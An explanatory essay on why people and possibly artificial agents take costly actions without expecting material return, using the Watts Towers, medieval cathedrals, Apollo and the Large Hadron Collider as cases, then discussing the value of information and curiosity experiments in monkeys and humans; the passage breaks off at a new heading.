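# Curiosity, status, identity and ritual as reasons for costly action in people and artificial agents

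## What does it mean to act without expecting a return?

People often give money or labour, or risk their safety, for no material gain. Medieval towns built cathedrals over several generations, governments pay for particle accelerators with no product in mind, and worshippers in several countries walk barefoot over hot coals. Economists, anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers variously explain such conduct by curiosity, status, identity or ritual. Researchers in artificial intelligence also want to know whether machines that plan and act for themselves would have motives of this kind. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "return" to mean at least three different things.

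In 1921 Sabato Rodia, an Italian immigrant also known as Simon, began building a set of towers in the yard of his small house in Watts, Los Angeles. He earned his living as a cement worker and tile setter, and according to park panels reproduced on the Historical Marker Database's *Watts Towers* page, he spent his evenings, weekends and holidays on the towers for 34 years. The Cultural Landscape Foundation's *Watts Towers of Simon Rodia State Historic Park, Los Angeles, CA* describes him working alone with a hammer, chisel, bucket, pliers and crowbar. The tallest spire reached nearly 100 feet. No client paid him. In 1955 he deeded the property to a neighbour and left the city. A year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watts Towers at 100* (2021), a man who hoped to open a taco stand there bought the towers for a reported $500.

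Rodia plainly wasn't after money, but his motive is harder to identify. Discover Los Angeles, a visitors' guide to the city, lists some of the reasons he gave over the years: the work kept him from drinking, he had lost his job, the people of the United States were nice, his wife was buried under the tallest tower, he wanted to do something big. The reason about his wife is hard to reconcile with the guide's own account that she left him soon after he started. In some of the other reasons, the towers are a means to something else, and in at least one, building them sounds like an end in itself.

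### Final and instrumental motives

A motive is instrumental when someone wants a thing because it helps them get something else, and final when they want it for its own sake. A patient who books a dentist's appointment wants it instrumentally, for the sake of healthy teeth. If Rodia built in order to stay sober, his motive for building was instrumental. If he wanted the towers to exist, and would have wanted that even if they had done nothing for him, his motive was final.

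Many writers say "intrinsic" when "final" would be more exact. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) say a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. A collector can prize a dull stamp for its own sake because it is the last surviving copy, even though that is not an internal property of the stamp. The distinction matters for relics, monuments and rites, which people often treasure for what they are connected to.

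An agent can want the same thing for its own sake or as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives survival as an example. Humans seem to value staying alive at least partly for its own sake, whereas an artificial agent might value its survival only because it has to be around to finish its work. Knowledge helps with almost any goal, and some people also want it when it helps with none. A rough test of whether an agent wants something for its own sake is whether it would still want it without any further benefit.

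Real motives are usually mixed. In April 1969 US Senator John Pastore asked the physicist Robert Wilson whether the accelerator Wilson hoped to build near Chicago had any value for national security. Perricone's *Some Words of Wilson* reprints the exchange. Wilson said it had none. He grouped the new knowledge with painting, sculpture and poetry, and said it had nothing to do directly with defending the country "except to make it worth defending". Pressed about competition with the Russians, he allowed that there might be some technological benefit in the long run. So he professed to want the knowledge for its own sake, but conceded an instrumental motive too. His claim is more believable than most of its kind, because citing a military use would have helped his case.

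Whether a motive is final is a separate question from whether the action is costly. An action is costly when it uses up resources, which here include time, labour and safety as well as money. Someone who hums while washing up has a final motive and uses up nothing by humming. A mining company uses up a great deal to dig a shaft, but its motive is instrumental. The puzzling cases are those where people give up a great deal and doing so does not seem to be a means to anything.

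### Three meanings of "return"

In the plainest sense, the return on an action is material: the resources it is expected to bring in, minus the resources it uses. What matters is the expectation at the time of the decision, so a shopkeeper who expected a profit but went bankrupt still acted expecting a return.

Biologists use a second meaning of return, reproductive success, which is how many descendants a way of behaving tends to leave. Rodia's towers seem to have brought him no return in this sense either, since by his own account he lost his wife because of his obsession with them. But a trait spreads or dwindles according to its average effect over many lives, so a disposition that ruins one man may still have helped most of the people who had it leave descendants.

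The third meaning comes from decision theory, where utility is a measure of how much an agent values an outcome by its own lights. Utility is neither money nor pleasure, although an agent may value both. Because outcomes are uncertain, the theory works with expected utility, the average of how much the agent values each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

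EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*),

where P is the probability of the outcome and U its utility. An agent that fits the theory picks the action with the highest total. (Why a rational agent should fit it at all is a matter for theorems that come up later, with identity and principle.)

An example shows how much the meanings can differ. A research project uses 100 units of resources. It has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a product worth 200 units and a 70 per cent chance of leading to nothing anyone can sell, so its average return is 60 units. In either case, it answers a question. The agent values knowing the answer at 50 units of utility and each unit of resources at one, and doing nothing has a utility of zero.

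| Outcome | Probability | Net resources | Value of knowing | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product worth 200 | 0.3 | +100 | 50 | +150 |
| Nothing to sell | 0.7 | −100 | 50 | −50 |
| Weighted average | | −40 | 50 | +10 |

The agent expects to lose 40 in resources but values the answer at 50, so it expects a net gain of 10 in utility and goes ahead. It would stop if it valued the answer at less than 40. It would also stop if the probability *q* of getting the answer were below 0.8, because its expected utility, 50*q* − 40, would then be negative. An agent that cared only about resources would turn the project down even if it were certain to get the answer.

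The 50 must not include any practical use of the answer. If the agent could use the answer in later projects, the expected gain would belong with the 60. Decision theorists' standard measure of that kind of usefulness is the value of information, which is how much an agent's expected result improves because it can learn something before it chooses. Bostrom points out that the usual formal models of the value of information assume that knowledge has no final value, so they would not include the 50.

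In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) estimated the costs and benefits of the world's largest particle accelerator, at CERN, near Geneva. They put the costs to 2025 at 13.5 billion euros, excluding scientists' pay, and the benefits at 16.4 billion. Most of the benefits were higher earnings for people who trained there and gains to firms and software users. But 3.2 billion was what they call existence value, the worth to the public of knowing that the discoveries have been made. Without it, the benefits come to 13.2 billion, slightly less than the costs.

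The existence value is the least reliable number in the sum. The team interviewed 1,027 people, mostly university students, in Italy, Spain, France and Britain, and asked whether they would contribute nothing, half a euro, one euro or two euros a year for thirty years. Of these, 73 per cent said they would give something. The team scaled the answers up to adults with higher education and assumed that everyone else would pay nothing, which probably makes the estimate too low. But people may also say they would pay more than they actually would, which would push the estimate up. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016), a paper from the same research programme, reports that the amounts are small compared with what people offer in similar surveys about nature and cultural heritage.

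A strict count of resources would also exclude another 2.1 billion euros of the benefits, which is the value of visits to CERN, time on its websites and attention to news about it. People enjoy these things, but they are not resources that the collider brings in. Without them the shortfall grows from 0.3 billion to 2.4 billion. However, Florio and colleagues deliberately valued all unforeseeable applications at zero, and a single important invention could close the gap. Their estimate also came more than twenty years after the spending began, so it is poor evidence of what the governments expected when they agreed to pay.

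The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), on CERN's proposed successor machine, argues by contrast that the value taxpayers attach to the research should be left out of the project's net present value, because it is a different kind of quantity from the benefits estimated there. The report treats it as a separate justification for the investment, because in CERN's member states this value exceeds the laboratory's annual operating budget of 1.4 billion Swiss francs. The two teams agree that the public values the knowledge but disagree about whether to add that value to the other benefits. From here on, "return" without a qualifier means material return, which excludes existence value.

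### Does anyone ever act without one?

No observation could disprove the claim that nobody acts without expecting a return, if "return" means utility. Economists commonly infer an agent's utilities from its choices, so whatever Rodia chose to do with his evenings must have had the highest expected utility for him. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Rational fools* (1977), calls this "definitional egoism" and observes that it requires only internal consistency of choice. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea fails this requirement, but a miser and a person who gives everything away can both meet it.

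The same move appears in arguments about psychological egoism, the view that everyone is ultimately motivated by what they take to be their own interest. *Psychological Egoism* (May 2011) gives the example of Pam, who risks her life to save Jim from a burning building. An egoist can reply that Pam did what she wanted to do and therefore served herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the weak version of the theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the trivial version. The Stanford entry compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with a soldier who pushes somebody else onto it. Each does what he most desires, so the trivial version counts them as equally selfish and therefore fails to describe selfishness. According to an earlier version of the Stanford entry, most egoists intend their theory to be an empirical one that observation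 could refute.

If "utility" meant something psychologists could measure apart from choice, such as felt satisfaction, they could test the claim that people always pursue it, and the claim might well be false. Decision theorists do not normally use the word this way.

If "return" means material gain, the claim that agents act only when they expect a return is empirical. One clear case of an agent pursuing a project that it expected to use up more than it brought in would refute the claim as a universal law. If "return" means reproductive success, the claim is still empirical but much harder to test, because a researcher would have to compare the descendants of people with and without the trait, ideally in the conditions in which the trait first spread.

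An agent can maximise its expected utility and lose resources by doing so, as the agent in the worked example does when it loses 40 units. It is therefore a mistake to argue that no rational agent would build an accelerator that loses money because every rational agent maximises its expected return. That argument uses "return" to mean utility in the premise and resources in the conclusion.

### A motive and the reason for having it

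A child reaches for ripe fruit because it tastes sweet. Sweetness is pleasant because the child's ancestors who liked sugar ate more of it, and the energy helped them survive and have children. Biologists call the first kind of explanation proximate and the second ultimate. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) write that proximate explanations describe how a behaviour works and ultimate explanations describe why it exists. A full account needs both, and they wrote the paper because they thought some research on human cooperation and culture had confused the two.

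Confusing proximate and ultimate explanations makes final motives seem to disappear. Suppose curiosity spread because curious animals found more food. A curious animal may still explore when it is full, because it wants to see what is behind a rock, and it need have no idea that exploring ever fed anyone. The evolutionary benefit therefore doesn't show that the animal "really" wants food. The word "ultimate" adds to the confusion because it has another use in the debate about egoism. When egoists say that Pam was ultimately seeking her own benefit, they are making a claim about her mind, which biologists would call a proximate explanation. Evidence that helping others was good for her ancestors' genes would not support that claim.

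So a motive can be final for the agent and also useful to the process that made the agent. That process may be design rather than natural selection. An engineer who trains a program to find its way through mazes may add an intrinsic reward, a training signal for something other than success at the task, such as reaching a place the program has not seen before. The engineer adds it because exploration tends to improve the results. We can't tell from the engineer's purpose whether the trained program seeks out new places for their own sake or only as a means of reaching the exit. A motive can also outlast its usefulness, as the human taste for sugar has since sugar became cheap.

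An agent may also choose, within its own lifetime, to start valuing something for its own sake. Bostrom describes an agent that loses good bargains because nobody trusts it to keep its word. It would gain by coming to value keeping its word as an end, provided that others could verify the change. Its reason for adopting the motive is instrumental, but the motive itself is final. He also mentions people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although they may not much care for children yet. Their reasons are less clear-cut. Some may want the experience and social role of a parent, which necessarily involve a change in what they value. Others, he suggests, may want for its own sake to become the kind of person who cares about somebody else.

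Forecasts about advanced artificial agents depend on whether those agents would value things for their own sake or only as a means to other goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence, an agent that reasons far better than any human, would share our scientific curiosity as a final value, although its designers might succeed in giving it that value. If it wanted knowledge only as a means, it would simulate its makers' past, settle space or spare humanity only where that served some other goal. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake might do some of these things even if they used more resources than they returned.

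## Have people undertaken large projects that were not expected to pay?

Rodia decided to build his towers, paid for them and did the work, so it is fairly easy to see that he expected no profit. On a large project, different people usually fill these roles. A king may order a tomb that farmers have to build, and a parliament may fund a machine that mainly benefits students and suppliers. Whether such a project had an expected return therefore depends on whose return is meant.

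A strict test should count a project if the people who decided on it expected, at the time, to get fewer resources out of it than they put in. Prestige and salvation do not count as resources. Resources count as theirs if they controlled them and could have used them for something else, even if other people had supplied them. Otherwise a king who used only his subjects' labour would profit from almost any project.

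### Göbekli Tepe and Giza

The oldest monuments are the hardest to judge. From around 9500 BCE, hunter-gatherers at Göbekli Tepe, in south-eastern Turkey, put up carved limestone pillars, some about five metres tall. Archaeologists can estimate how much labour the pillars took, but the builders left no writing, and nobody knows who proposed the work, who fed the workers or what anyone hoped to get from it. If scattered groups met there to exchange food, tools and marriage partners, the practical benefits could easily have outweighed the labour.

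Egyptians built the Great Pyramid at Giza for King Khufu around 2600 BCE. It stood about 146 metres high and contains roughly 2.3 million blocks. Herodotus, writing some two thousand years later, put the workforce at 100,000 men, but archaeologists now tend to favour a much smaller number. In 2013 excavators on the Red Sea coast found papyri on which an official named Merer had logged his crew's trips carrying limestone to Giza. Merer did not record why the king wanted a pyramid.

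Egyptologists infer the motive from the building's use as a royal tomb and from religious texts about the king's life after death. The earliest such texts inside a pyramid date from about two centuries after Khufu. If Khufu wanted an afterlife, the return he expected was not material. But if he and his officials also believed that a properly buried king would keep the harvests coming, they did expect a material return, and for this test it doesn't matter that the belief was false.

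Khufu may also have gained in a more ordinary way. Officials who learn to move and feed thousands of workers can collect taxes more effectively too, so a ruler may profit from a building project while the villages that supply the labour lose by it. (Some scholars explain monuments as displays of power, an idea that comes up later with ritual and religion.)

### Cathedrals and their donors

Eltjo Buringh, Bruce Campbell, Auke Rijpma and Jan Luiten van Zanden collected the building histories of 1,695 churches in western Europe between 700 and 1500, and calculated the square metres of new church built per person. According to *Medieval church building boom* (2024), a summary of their study, construction increased after 1000, grew rapidly in the twelfth century and levelled off by 1300. It fell steeply as the Great Famine and the Black Death struck, and began to recover in the early 1400s.

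Wealth and population usually drove these changes, but the team also points to politics and religion. England built heavily after the Norman Conquest, when its new rulers wanted to assert their presence. Southern France was an exception to the general decline of the fourteenth century, perhaps because the Church was celebrating its suppression of the Cathars, a heretical movement.

A single medieval church could be very expensive. The Critic's *A window into the medieval mind* says Salisbury Cathedral cost 40,000 marks, or roughly £27,000 in the money of the time, and the great church at Westminster about £40,000. Prak (2008) guesses in *Megastructures of the Middle Ages* that building of all kinds made up perhaps as much as five per cent of the western European economy.

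Salvo and Weisdorf (2026), in *Holy Growth*, measured the link between church building and wealth using data on more than 50,000 church buildings in Italy. Between 1328 and 1861, a one per cent rise in the long-run trend of income per head went with about 1.7 per cent more new church area, though this estimate is imprecise. A one per cent rise in the population trend went with about 1.5 per cent more new area. Short-run booms and slumps made no clear difference. Salvo and Weisdorf conclude that church building reflects economic performance rather than changes in religiosity.

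The link between church building and income doesn't settle whether anyone expected churches to pay. Households buy more luxuries when they are richer, and businesses invest more when they have more money and customers, so church building would follow income whether churches were an expense or an investment. Rijpma, Buringh and colleagues (2017) say in *Church building and the economy during Europe’s ‘Age of the Cathedrals’, 700-1500*, an earlier version of the European study, that it is debatable whether so much construction helped a poor economy or burdened it.

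Some economists think the Church did expect a return. Bercea, Ekelund and Tollison (2005), in *Cathedral Building as an Entry‐Deterring Device*, argue that the Church deliberately built more capacity than it needed in order to keep rival religions out, as a firm might build an oversized factory to discourage competitors. On their account, the plan eventually failed when Protestants entered the market in the sixteenth century. But a large cathedral could discourage rivals even if nobody built it for that purpose. Mourao, in *The Cycle of Medieval Cathedrals*, finds that in Spain an old or valued cathedral made new ones in the surrounding dioceses less likely. That fits rivalry between neighbouring bishops at least as well as a common strategy against heretics. The historian David d'Avray has criticised Ekelund and Tollison's wider work on the medieval Church. *Analyzing the medieval church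 through an economic lens*, a reply in *Public Choice*, accepts some of his historical objections but defends the economic approach.

Bishops paid only part of the cost of building cathedrals. Vroom, in *Financing Cathedral Building in the Middle Ages*, describes contributions from the bishop, the cathedral's clergy, the sovereign, the city and, above all, the faithful of the diocese. Fund-raisers took relics on tour and offered indulgences, which promised donors relief from punishment for their sins. The Critic reports that the church at Amiens had to buy off restive townspeople with a 25 per cent tax cut.

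The best evidence about donors comes from Milan, where the archbishop announced a new cathedral in 1386. Saltamacchia (2019), in *A Button, an Egg, a Piece of Cheese*, finds that the project relied almost entirely on voluntary gifts from many citizens. Officials listed the gifts day by day, along with any reasons the donors gave. The great majority of the total came from hundreds of small gifts, according to Saltamacchia (2018), in *Living Stones of the Duomo*.

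She tells the story of Caterina di Abbiateguazzone, a poor woman who carried bricks for the builders. In November 1387 Caterina gave the cathedral the shabby fur that kept her warm. A man recognised it at the auction the next day, bought it for one lira and returned it to her. When the officials learned that she had given everything she owned, they gave her three gold florins for a pilgrimage to Rome. Caterina ended up with more than she had given, but there is no sign that she expected to.

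Marco Carelli, one of the richest merchants in northern Italy, made the cathedral heir to his whole estate, worth more than 35,000 ducats. When the councillors in charge of the building asked him for a small advance, he thought about it for a few months, then gave them the whole estate at once and lived his last years penniless. Saltamacchia (2011), in *The Donation of Marco Carelli*, considers a place in heaven and a desire for fame among the possible motives. In *For the Salvation of His Soul?* she rejects the stock figure of the greedy merchant who pays his way into heaven, although Carelli had faced charges of usury while serving unpaid as a cathedral officer, which might suggest that he was buying forgiveness. On either view, he can't have expected the gift to make him richer.

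Donors gave their reasons to cathedral officials, which probably encouraged them to sound devout. An inscription from 1480 is more revealing. A captain serving the Sforza, then the rulers of Milan, paid to decorate the Virgin's altar and had verses set up there thanking her for his fame, honours and offices, and asking for mercy and eternal joy. He evidently believed that the Virgin had advanced his career, and if he hoped the altar would bring him further promotion, he was expecting a material return.

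### Apollo

The American programme to land people on the Moon is recent enough that its budget documents and some of the president's private conversations survive. Casey Dreier used the budget documents to reconstruct the programme's cost for the Planetary Society, a space-advocacy group. American taxpayers paid 25.8 billion dollars for Project Apollo itself, and 28 billion in total with the Gemini flights and robotic probes that prepared the way. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* converts the total to 338 billion in 2020 dollars, although a spreadsheet of Dreier's data gives an adjusted total of 326 billion.

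President Kennedy approved the Moon landing in the spring of 1961, shortly after the Soviet Union put the first person into space. In May, James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, signed a memorandum recommending it. They wrote that successes in space bring a country prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value would not justify the cost by ordinary standards. John Logsdon, a historian who has written at length about the decision, also treats prestige as central to it.

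Kennedy's priorities are clearest in a secretly recorded meeting of November 1962. Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* traces the meeting to a quarrel inside NASA. Brainerd Holmes, who ran crewed spaceflight, had apparently let *Time* magazine know that the lunar programme badly needed more money and that Webb did not fully support it. The *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records that the budget director and the president's science adviser were present. According to the JFK Library (2001), which released the tape, Kennedy could have spread the money more widely across the space programme, but he pressed Webb to concentrate on reaching the Moon before the Soviet Union. During the argument, which NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* analyses, he told Webb, "I'm not that interested in space." He was talking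 about how to divide a budget, but the remark makes it hard to believe that curiosity was his main motive.

Kennedy later had doubts about the cost as well. In another recorded conversation with Webb, released by the JFK Library (2011), he asked why the country should spend "that kind of dough" to put a man on the Moon, and said that without a military use the programme would look like a stunt. The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) cautions that the recording was made when his enthusiasm was perhaps at its lowest, 28 months after he announced the goal. Still, if he had approved the programme because of a military use, he would hardly have needed to look for one.

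The prestige could be seen as an investment, since it may have protected American resources in the long run if it won allies and discouraged the Soviet Union. But such an indirect gain is very hard to compare with a cost in dollars, and Webb and McNamara did not try. Kennedy also stood to gain politically from a success that taxpayers would pay for, but votes are not resources in the sense used here, and he could have put the money into programmes with a more obvious payoff.

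### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN paid for the collider out of its regular budget and loans, without a special grant from its member states. Universities, laboratories and governments in many countries contributed to the detectors, the instruments that record the collisions. The total cost over 33 years was similar to NASA's budget for 2014.

Florio and colleagues calculated the collider's net present value, which is the sum of its benefits and costs after an adjustment for when they occur:

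NPV = Σ (*B*ₜ − *C*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ + *V*.

Here *B*ₜ and *C*ₜ are the benefits and costs in year *t*, counted from 2013, and *V* is the existence value. The discount rate *r* is 3 per cent, so a future euro counts for less than a euro now.

| Benefit | Billion euros |
|---|---|
| Higher earnings for people who trained there | 5.5 |
| Gains to suppliers and to users of free software | 5.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.3 |
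| Visits, websites and news coverage | 2.1 |
| Existence value | 3.2 |
| Total | 16.4 |

The training figure covers about 36,800 students and young researchers. The team surveyed 384 current and former trainees, and those who already had jobs thought their time at the collider had raised their pay by 9.3 per cent on average. The team increased this to 11.8 per cent to allow for moves into better-paid industries, then applied it to a 40-year career. They would have preferred to compare former trainees with similar people who had trained elsewhere, but most of the trainees had been at the collider too recently. People who went to CERN may already have been unusually able, so the true effect of the training could be smaller.

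The software estimate is less reliable. GEANT4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter, accounts for 2.8 billion euros of it, almost as much as the project's expected surplus of 2.9 billion. Florio and colleagues assumed that each outside user that had not helped develop GEANT4 saved the full cost of producing such a program. Some of those users might instead have shared the cost of a substitute or done without one.

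The surplus disappears without the existence value, as the previous section explained, and the team's method of estimating that value favours the project. They multiplied what people said they would pay each year by thirty without discounting, on the grounds that existence value belongs to a single moment. At the 3 per cent rate they used for everything else, thirty annual payments would be worth about 2.1 billion instead of 3.2 billion, and the surplus would shrink to about 1.8 billion. They ran their model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities and found less than a 9 per cent chance that costs would exceed benefits, but that result depends on counting the existence value.

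On a strict count of resources, the shortfall is larger than the 2.4 billion given earlier. The team left out both the papers written by the collider's own scientists and the pay they received for writing them, because it assumed the two were equal in value. A strict count would include the pay, because scientists' working time is a resource, but would exclude papers valued only for their contribution to physics. Around 10,000 scientists were working on the experiments at any one time, so the omitted pay must be large.

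In the 1990s governments had little evidence about whether the collider would pay for itself. Florio and colleagues note that economists had avoided cost-benefit analysis of research facilities because nobody could predict the economic benefits of the science. Governments did know that building the collider would train people and bring contracts to industry. Companies in six countries, including France, Switzerland and Italy, received 78 per cent of CERN's procurement spending between 1995 and 2013, so some governments could reasonably hope that part of their contribution would return to their own firms as contracts.

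### Bad forecasts and abandoned plans

People who lose money on a large project may have expected a profit, like the bankrupt shopkeeper in the previous section. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) estimates that the world spends 6 to 9 trillion dollars a year on megaprojects, about 8 per cent of global output. Many of these are railways, dams and power stations, which are supposed to be worth their cost. Flyvbjerg's *Introduction* (2017) to *The Oxford Handbook of Megaproject Management* describes what he calls an iron law, that megaprojects run over budget and over time and deliver less than their promoters promised.

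Suppose a city builds a railway that it expects to cost 100 and bring in 130, but the railway costs 150 and brings in 90. A historian who has only the final accounts will see a loss of 60 and may conclude that the city did not care about money, even though it expected to gain 30. To show that the city was indifferent to the return, the historian needs the forecast it had when it decided to build.

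Flyvbjerg also argues that the worst projects are often the ones that get built, which he calls "survival of the unfittest". This can happen even if nobody lies, because when a government chooses among several proposals, the one that looks best on paper is likely to be one whose promoters have made a large mistake in its favour. The economist Albert Hirschman thought such ignorance could be a blessing, because people who underestimate a project's difficulties also underestimate their ability to overcome them. Flyvbjerg rejects this idea as unfounded and thinks it has done harm.

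Over-optimism may itself come from motives other than money. Flyvbjerg lists political, technological, economic and aesthetic attractions that lead decision makers to underestimate the risks of very large projects and overestimate the benefits. A minister might love the design of a bridge and then sincerely believe a forecast that the tolls will cover its cost. The bridge would fail the strict test because the minister expected it to pay, even though he might never have looked at the forecast if he had disliked the design. The test therefore excludes some projects that people undertook mainly for reasons other than money.

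Surviving monuments are a biased sample of what people considered building. In 1339 Siena began to enlarge its cathedral into one of the biggest in Europe, but it gave up after the Black Death. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle collider in Texas that would have been larger than CERN's, after spending about two billion dollars and seeing the estimated cost rise sharply. An unfinished wall in Siena and some tunnels in Texas remain, but most plans that people dropped because of cost have left much less. Salvo and Weisdorf check whether the loss of old churches could have distorted their results, but no catalogue covers the churches that people decided not to build. Anyone who looks only at finished monuments will therefore underestimate how much people care about cost.

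### Which projects pass the test?

Apollo is the clearest case of a large project that was not expected to pay. Kennedy's advisers had told him in writing that projects of this kind might not be worth their cost by ordinary standards, and he went ahead, mainly because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Apollo is therefore good evidence that governments will spend enormous sums without expecting the money back, but not that they will do so out of curiosity.

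Carelli's and Caterina's gifts also pass, if we judge each donor's decision to give rather than the archbishop's decision to build. On the available evidence, the clergy and city councils who commissioned cathedrals do not pass, because other people met much of the cost and a famous church with relics could attract offerings for centuries.

The Great Pyramid was probably not expected to pay, because a sealed tomb brings in no income, but this judgment depends on guesses about what Khufu believed. There is too little evidence to classify Göbekli Tepe.

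The collider nearly qualifies as a project that was not expected to pay. By later estimates it uses more resources than it brings in, at least until somebody finds an application for its discoveries, but the governments that approved it had no such estimates. Some ministers may have assumed that training, contracts and unforeseen inventions would cover the cost, and others may never have asked. Going ahead without a forecast is weaker evidence than going ahead despite a forecast loss, but it means they were willing to pay for knowledge before anyone had shown them a profit.

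## Do people and animals pay for information they cannot use?

The governments that paid for the Large Hadron Collider could also hope for training and contracts from it, so their spending does not show how much they valued the knowledge alone. Experimenters can separate knowledge from its practical uses by offering people or animals information that cannot change what they will receive, and observing whether the subjects give up money, water or comfort to get it.

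### What a survey is worth to a treasure hunter

Suppose treasure worth 100 lies under a patch of ground with probability 0.1, and digging costs 20. Digging brings in 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 on average, so an agent that cares only about resources doesn't dig and gets 0. With a survey that shows for certain whether the treasure is there, the agent can dig only if it is, and gain 80. The average gain is then 0.1 × 80 = 8, so the survey is worth 8.

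The general formula for the value of information compares the best an agent can do after looking with the best it can do without looking:

VOI = Σₖ P(*E*ₖ) × maxₐ EU(*a* given *E*ₖ) − maxₐ EU(*a*).

Here the *E*ₖ are the possible results of the observation, and maxₐ picks the action with the highest expected utility.

An agent that pays 12 for the survey loses 4 in resources on average. If it has the odds right and gets nothing else out of the survey, it must value knowing for its own sake at 4 or more. But an agent that wrongly put the chance of treasure at 0.15 would value the survey at 0.15 × 80 = 12, and could pay that price without being curious.

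Information can also be useless even when it changes the odds. Suppose the agent has a metal detector that always beeps over the treasure but sometimes beeps over empty ground too, and digging is worthwhile only if the chance of treasure is above 0.2. If the chance is still below 0.2 after a beep, the agent shouldn't dig whether or not the detector beeps.

| False alarms over empty ground | Chance of treasure after a beep | Value of the detector |
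|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 8 |
| 30% of the time | 0.27 | 2.6 |
| 60% of the time | 0.16 | 0 |

A beep from the worst detector raises the chance of treasure from 0.10 to 0.16, but the agent would not dig either way.

None of the values in the table is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally: an ideal agent that can look for free before it chooses expects to do at least as well as if it had chosen straight away. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which rests on a simple inequality. For any quantity *f* that depends on an action *j* and a result *k*,

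Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result, while on the right it has to pick one action for all of them. An agent that has looked can always ignore what it saw and do what it would have done anyway, so looking cannot make its prospects worse. It gains nothing if the same action is best whatever it sees. Frank Ramsey proved something similar before Good, in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

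The theorem assumes that the information is free, meaning that getting it involves nothing the agent minds, such as fright or a spoiled surprise. It also assumes that looking does not change the events the agent is betting on. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" without such restrictions. *Can free evidence be bad* argues that the result also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose.

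The theorem implies that taking free information is weak evidence of curiosity. An agent with no curiosity would take it whenever it might be useful, and would have no reason to refuse it when it was useless. It is better evidence of curiosity when an agent gives up something of value for information it cannot use.

### Paying for early news of a gamble

Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin (2015) let rhesus macaques choose between two kinds of gamble for a drink. The monkey learned at once whether it had won with one kind, but had to wait to find out with the other. The drink arrived at the same time either way. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys chose the early news even when the possible winnings were up to 25 per cent smaller. Their preference for early news was stronger when more was at stake.

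The news may have had a use, since a monkey that knows a drink is coming can get its mouth ready and perhaps enjoy the drink more. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) addressed this by showing their four monkeys the outcome shortly before the juice arrived, whichever gamble they had chosen. Earlier news still affected every monkey's choices, and one monkey would give up juice equal to 16 per cent of the average expected reward to get it.

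The same team gave a similar task to 565 people. Each offer showed four stacks of one-cent coins, and the computer would pay out one stack at random. The colour of the offer showed whether the player would learn early which stack it was. People chose the informative offer 69 per cent of the time and would give up an average of one cent for it, or 17 per cent of the average expected reward.

That 17 per cent probably overstates how much people wanted the news. They would pay 1.06 cents on average when the outcome was uncertain, but also 0.72 cents when it was certain, so only about a third of the price depended on uncertainty. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some players wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts. The team also used a questionnaire to check whether players had mistaken the informative colour for one that paid more coins, and found that this did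 not explain why people paid more when they were more uncertain.

In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016), 40 people played a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. During the 18-second wait for each result, five cards turned over one at a time. Players chose beforehand between two sets of cards. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss, while in the other the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted only if the player won. At the top price, choosing it reduced a player's expected winnings from 10 cents a round to 7.5.

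The players chose the informative cards in 44 per cent of rounds, less often as the price rose, and gave up 2.9 per cent of the available winnings on average. They sometimes bought the information at every price, but this alone is weak evidence, because a few careless key presses would have the same effect. A more convincing result comes from comparing a model in which people care only about money with one in which they also dislike staying uncertain, some more than others. The second model explained the choices of 37 of the 40 players better, and it still did better overall when the team left out the rounds in which the information was free. In a second experiment, 40 new players gave up a similar share of their winnings and were slightly keener on the information when the cards turned over faster.

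Other animals make similar choices. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* describes pigeons that prefer an option averaging two food pellets to a guaranteed three, provided that the smaller option comes with a signal of how much food to expect. Starlings accept a lower chance of food in exchange for such a signal. In *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) used smells as signals and found that mice also choose to learn about a reward they cannot change. However, capuchin monkeys did not show this preference in one experiment, possibly because they were not paying attention to the signals.

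Much of the human evidence comes from a single research group. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* lists the group's earlier experiments, in which people gave up winnings, paid small sums, exerted physical effort and endured pain to learn the results of lotteries that had already been decided. The experiment with 565 people is therefore valuable because it is larger and comes from a different laboratory, even if those people were paying partly for something other than information.

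### Risking shocks and pain

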